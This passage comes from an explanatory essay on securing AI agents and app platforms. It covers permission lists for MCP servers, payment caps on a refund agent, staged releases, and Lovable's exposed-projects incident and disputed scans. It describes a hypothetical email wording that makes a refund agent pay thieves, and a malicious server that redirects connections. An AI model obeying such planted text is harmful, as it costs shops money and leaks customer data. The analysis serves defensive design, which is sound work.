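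In one example, a map server's code secretly replaces Google's address with an attacker's. The container would block the connection to the attacker even if nobody had read the code.

The lists are cheap to write. An AI system wrote two for each of 296 popular servers, one in each of two permission vocabularies, for $99.25, or about 17 cents a list. The researchers sent 96 lists to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct as they stood. Somebody still has to correct the rest, because a tool breaks if its list is too short and can do things it shouldn't if the list is too long. The checks slow a tool by only 0.6 milliseconds on average.

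AgentBound cannot stop misuse of the access a tool needs for its job. The founders' refund tool has to contact the payment provider, so AgentBound would allow the connection even if the money went to a thief. The software also installs each package before it closes off the network, so a malicious installation script could presumably send data out. And it relies on users to approve sensible permissions, but many OpenClaw users grew tired of such requests and switched them off.

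### A $50 cap on refunds

The founders can deal with the misuse that AgentBound allows by limiting the payments. Testing reduces the number of faults, but a payment limit reduces the damage from faults that nobody has found.

Suppose a certain wording in an email makes the agent pay any refund the sender asks for. If a thief requests $2,000 ten times a day and nobody notices for a week, the shop loses $140,000. If the refund tool limits each payment to $50, ten requests a day cost the shop $3,500 over the same week.

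A determined thief would send more emails. At 200 a day, the loss under the $50 cap would be $70,000, so the founders also need a daily limit. If the tool stops paying once a shop has refunded $1,000 that day, then

greatest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

which comes to $7,000 for the week. The chance of a fault does not appear in this formula, so the founders don't have to estimate it. The rule of three, by contrast, bounds only the failure rate. The limit does have to sit in the payment tool or with the payment provider, not in the agent's instructions.

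The caps also change the best release date. In the earlier example, untested software caused $200,000 of expected harm, and founders with rivals lost $20,000 for each month of delay. Suppose the caps remove 80% of the harm.

| Founders with rivals | Months of testing | Expected harm left at release |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for all the harm, no caps | 2.3 | $20,000 |
| Pay for all the harm, with caps | 0.7 | $20,000 |
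| Pay for 20% of the harm, no caps | 0.7 | $100,000 |
| Pay for 20% of the harm, with caps | 0 | $40,000 |

Founders who pay for all the harm can release 1.6 months earlier with no increase in expected harm. Founders who pay for only a fifth of the harm stop testing, but their customers are safer than before.

The caps help most when cash is short. Founders who could afford only one month of testing had to release with about $73,600 of expected harm remaining. With the caps, they need only 0.7 months of testing to reduce expected harm to $20,000. The caps take a few lines of code and let these founders reach the same level of expected harm as the grant for 1.3 more months of testing would have.

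Caps also create work for shops. If a fifth of a shop's 200 weekly complaints involve more than $50, its staff must handle 40 by hand, which takes two hours at three minutes each. If the payment provider imposed the same starting limits on every new agent, the founders would at least not lose customers to a rival without a cap. The caps also don't stop shoppers' addresses from leaking. For that, the founders would have to limit which customer records the agent can open, for example to the one order behind each complaint.

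A staged release limits the damage further. With three pilot shops, the agent can pay out at most $21,000 in a week, compared with $700,000 for 100 shops. In five weeks, three shops could also produce the 3,000 clean runs needed to rule out a 1-in-1,000 failure rate, and the founders could wait for that result before adding more. If the other 97 shops were ready to sign up immediately, the delay would cost about $5,600 in revenue. Platforms could make this routine by raising a new agent's limits as its record grows.

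### The vulnerability report that Lovable left open

Platforms have to do this work reliably, and their record is mixed. The AI app builder Lovable had eight million users and a valuation of $6.6 billion by early 2026. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a flaw that let anyone with a free account read other users' source code and use it to find some of their database passwords. One affected project, from a Danish non-profit, held names, job titles and payment customer numbers.

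The flaw originated in an old default. Projects were public, and only paying users could make theirs private. Lovable said it had wanted people to browse each other's work for ideas. It gave free users a private option in May 2025 and made projects private by default in December. It also changed its software so that outsiders could no longer read the chats on public projects, but in February 2026 it accidentally made those chats readable again while reorganising how its systems handled permissions.

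SoftwareSeni's *Lovable's 48-Day Exposure and the 6.6 Billion Dollar BOLA Vulnerability*, drawing on Lovable's incident report, dates that mistake to 3 February and the first outside report to 22 February. Another report followed on 3 March. Its sender published the flaw 48 days later, and Lovable deployed a fix within two hours. The exposure had lasted 76 days.

Lovable's first public reply was "We did not suffer a data breach." The company blamed unclear documentation and said it had always meant the code of public projects to be visible. It then apologised for that statement and explained that HackerOne, the company handling its vulnerability reports, had closed them because HackerOne's staff thought the chats were meant to be visible. Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, later wrote that the disclosure process "was broken" and that this was Lovable's fault, not HackerOne's.

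The researcher's accusation that Lovable protected new projects in March and knowingly left old ones open remains disputed. The Stack's *lovable spews user data says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* quotes the researcher on a test in which a project from April 2026 blocked access while an older one by the same developer returned all its code. Lovable's switch to private projects in December could also explain this result, if the April project was private.

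Lack of money is a poor explanation, because Lovable had raised $330 million in December. The Next Web blames a market that rewards growth over security, but the timeline does not show that Lovable delayed a repair to keep growing. Outdated instructions for the people who read the reports seem to be a more direct cause. Competition for users may have mattered earlier, when Lovable kept free projects open and charged for privacy.

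The case also shows how a platform concentrates risk. One mistake reopened chats on public projects across the whole service, and one fix closed them again. If thousands of builders had run their own servers, the servers would not all have failed on the same day, but many would probably still be running the faulty version.

### Scans and false confidence

A platform's check can make builders careless if they think it covers more than it does. In April 2025, after a researcher showed that outsiders could read data in Lovable-built apps, the company added a security scan. Superblocks, which competes with Lovable and so has an interest in criticizing it, says in *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* that the scan checked only whether an app had access rules, not whether they worked. Such a scan would pass a rule that lets everyone read everything.

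Lovable now scans for missing access rules whenever a user publishes an app, but a more thorough scan runs only if the user starts it. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Lovable says its scans cannot guarantee complete security. A non-specialist may still stop checking after a clean result.

Cornelißen also describes a November analysis in which Crissy Field, a German security firm, examined 34,545 Lovable projects that stored data with Supabase. In 24,664 of them (71%), the page sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in, and in 7,403 of those projects the records included email addresses. Much of this data may have been public on purpose, and some of the addresses were business contacts or test entries. But the firm also found more than 1,000 records containing passport numbers, which are unlikely to have been published deliberately. The sample came from a web archive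 and doesn't represent all Lovable apps, and Crissy Field sells security checks.

Lovable calls the problem industry-wide, and its documentation makes users responsible for their apps' security. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that Lovable disputes the 2025 flaw because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting its app's data. Such terms leave the cost of safety with users, who are the least able to find the faults.

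### What a platform gains by being strict

A platform is in some ways better suited than a small builder to bear the cost of safety. Lovable has billions of dollars to lose, while the founders' company has $50,000, so the threat of damages or a ruined reputation should affect Lovable more. But if its contracts pass the responsibility to builders, Lovable may lose more by being strict about safety than by being lax.

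Suppose a host has 10,000 customers who each pay $20 a month, and 5% of them leave when it makes login compulsory. The host loses $10,000 a month. If compulsory login prevents two leaks a month that would each have cost strangers $40,000, the public gains $80,000 a month, but the host receives almost none of it. A host that considers only its own income will leave login optional, so competition between platforms can weaken safety even when every platform is rich. If every host had to require login, builders couldn't switch to one that didn't, and most of the loss would disappear.

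Competition doesn't have to lead to less safe defaults. The makers of Grok and ChatGPT compete for many of the same users but chose opposite defaults. Supabase closed its tables although it knew the change would break some customers' software, and Lovable made projects private while it was growing fast. Safe defaults may help companies that sell to large businesses win customers.

Stricter platforms would also have more power over small builders. A marketplace that sells its own refund agent could delay a rival's and call the delay a security review. Even an honest reviewer can make mistakes, as ClawHub's scanners did with hundreds of harmless skills. A mistaken removal lasting a month would use up a quarter of the founders' cash. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a quick appeal would reduce this danger, but the marketplace would have to pay for staff to handle the reviews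 and appeals.

Builders who dislike the rules can also leave. Much agent software is free to download, and anyone can rent a server and run it without a marketplace's approval. Those who leave are likely to include many whose agents would have failed the review. The marketplace's safety record would then improve, but the unsafe agents would keep running elsewhere without its scans, caps or warnings.
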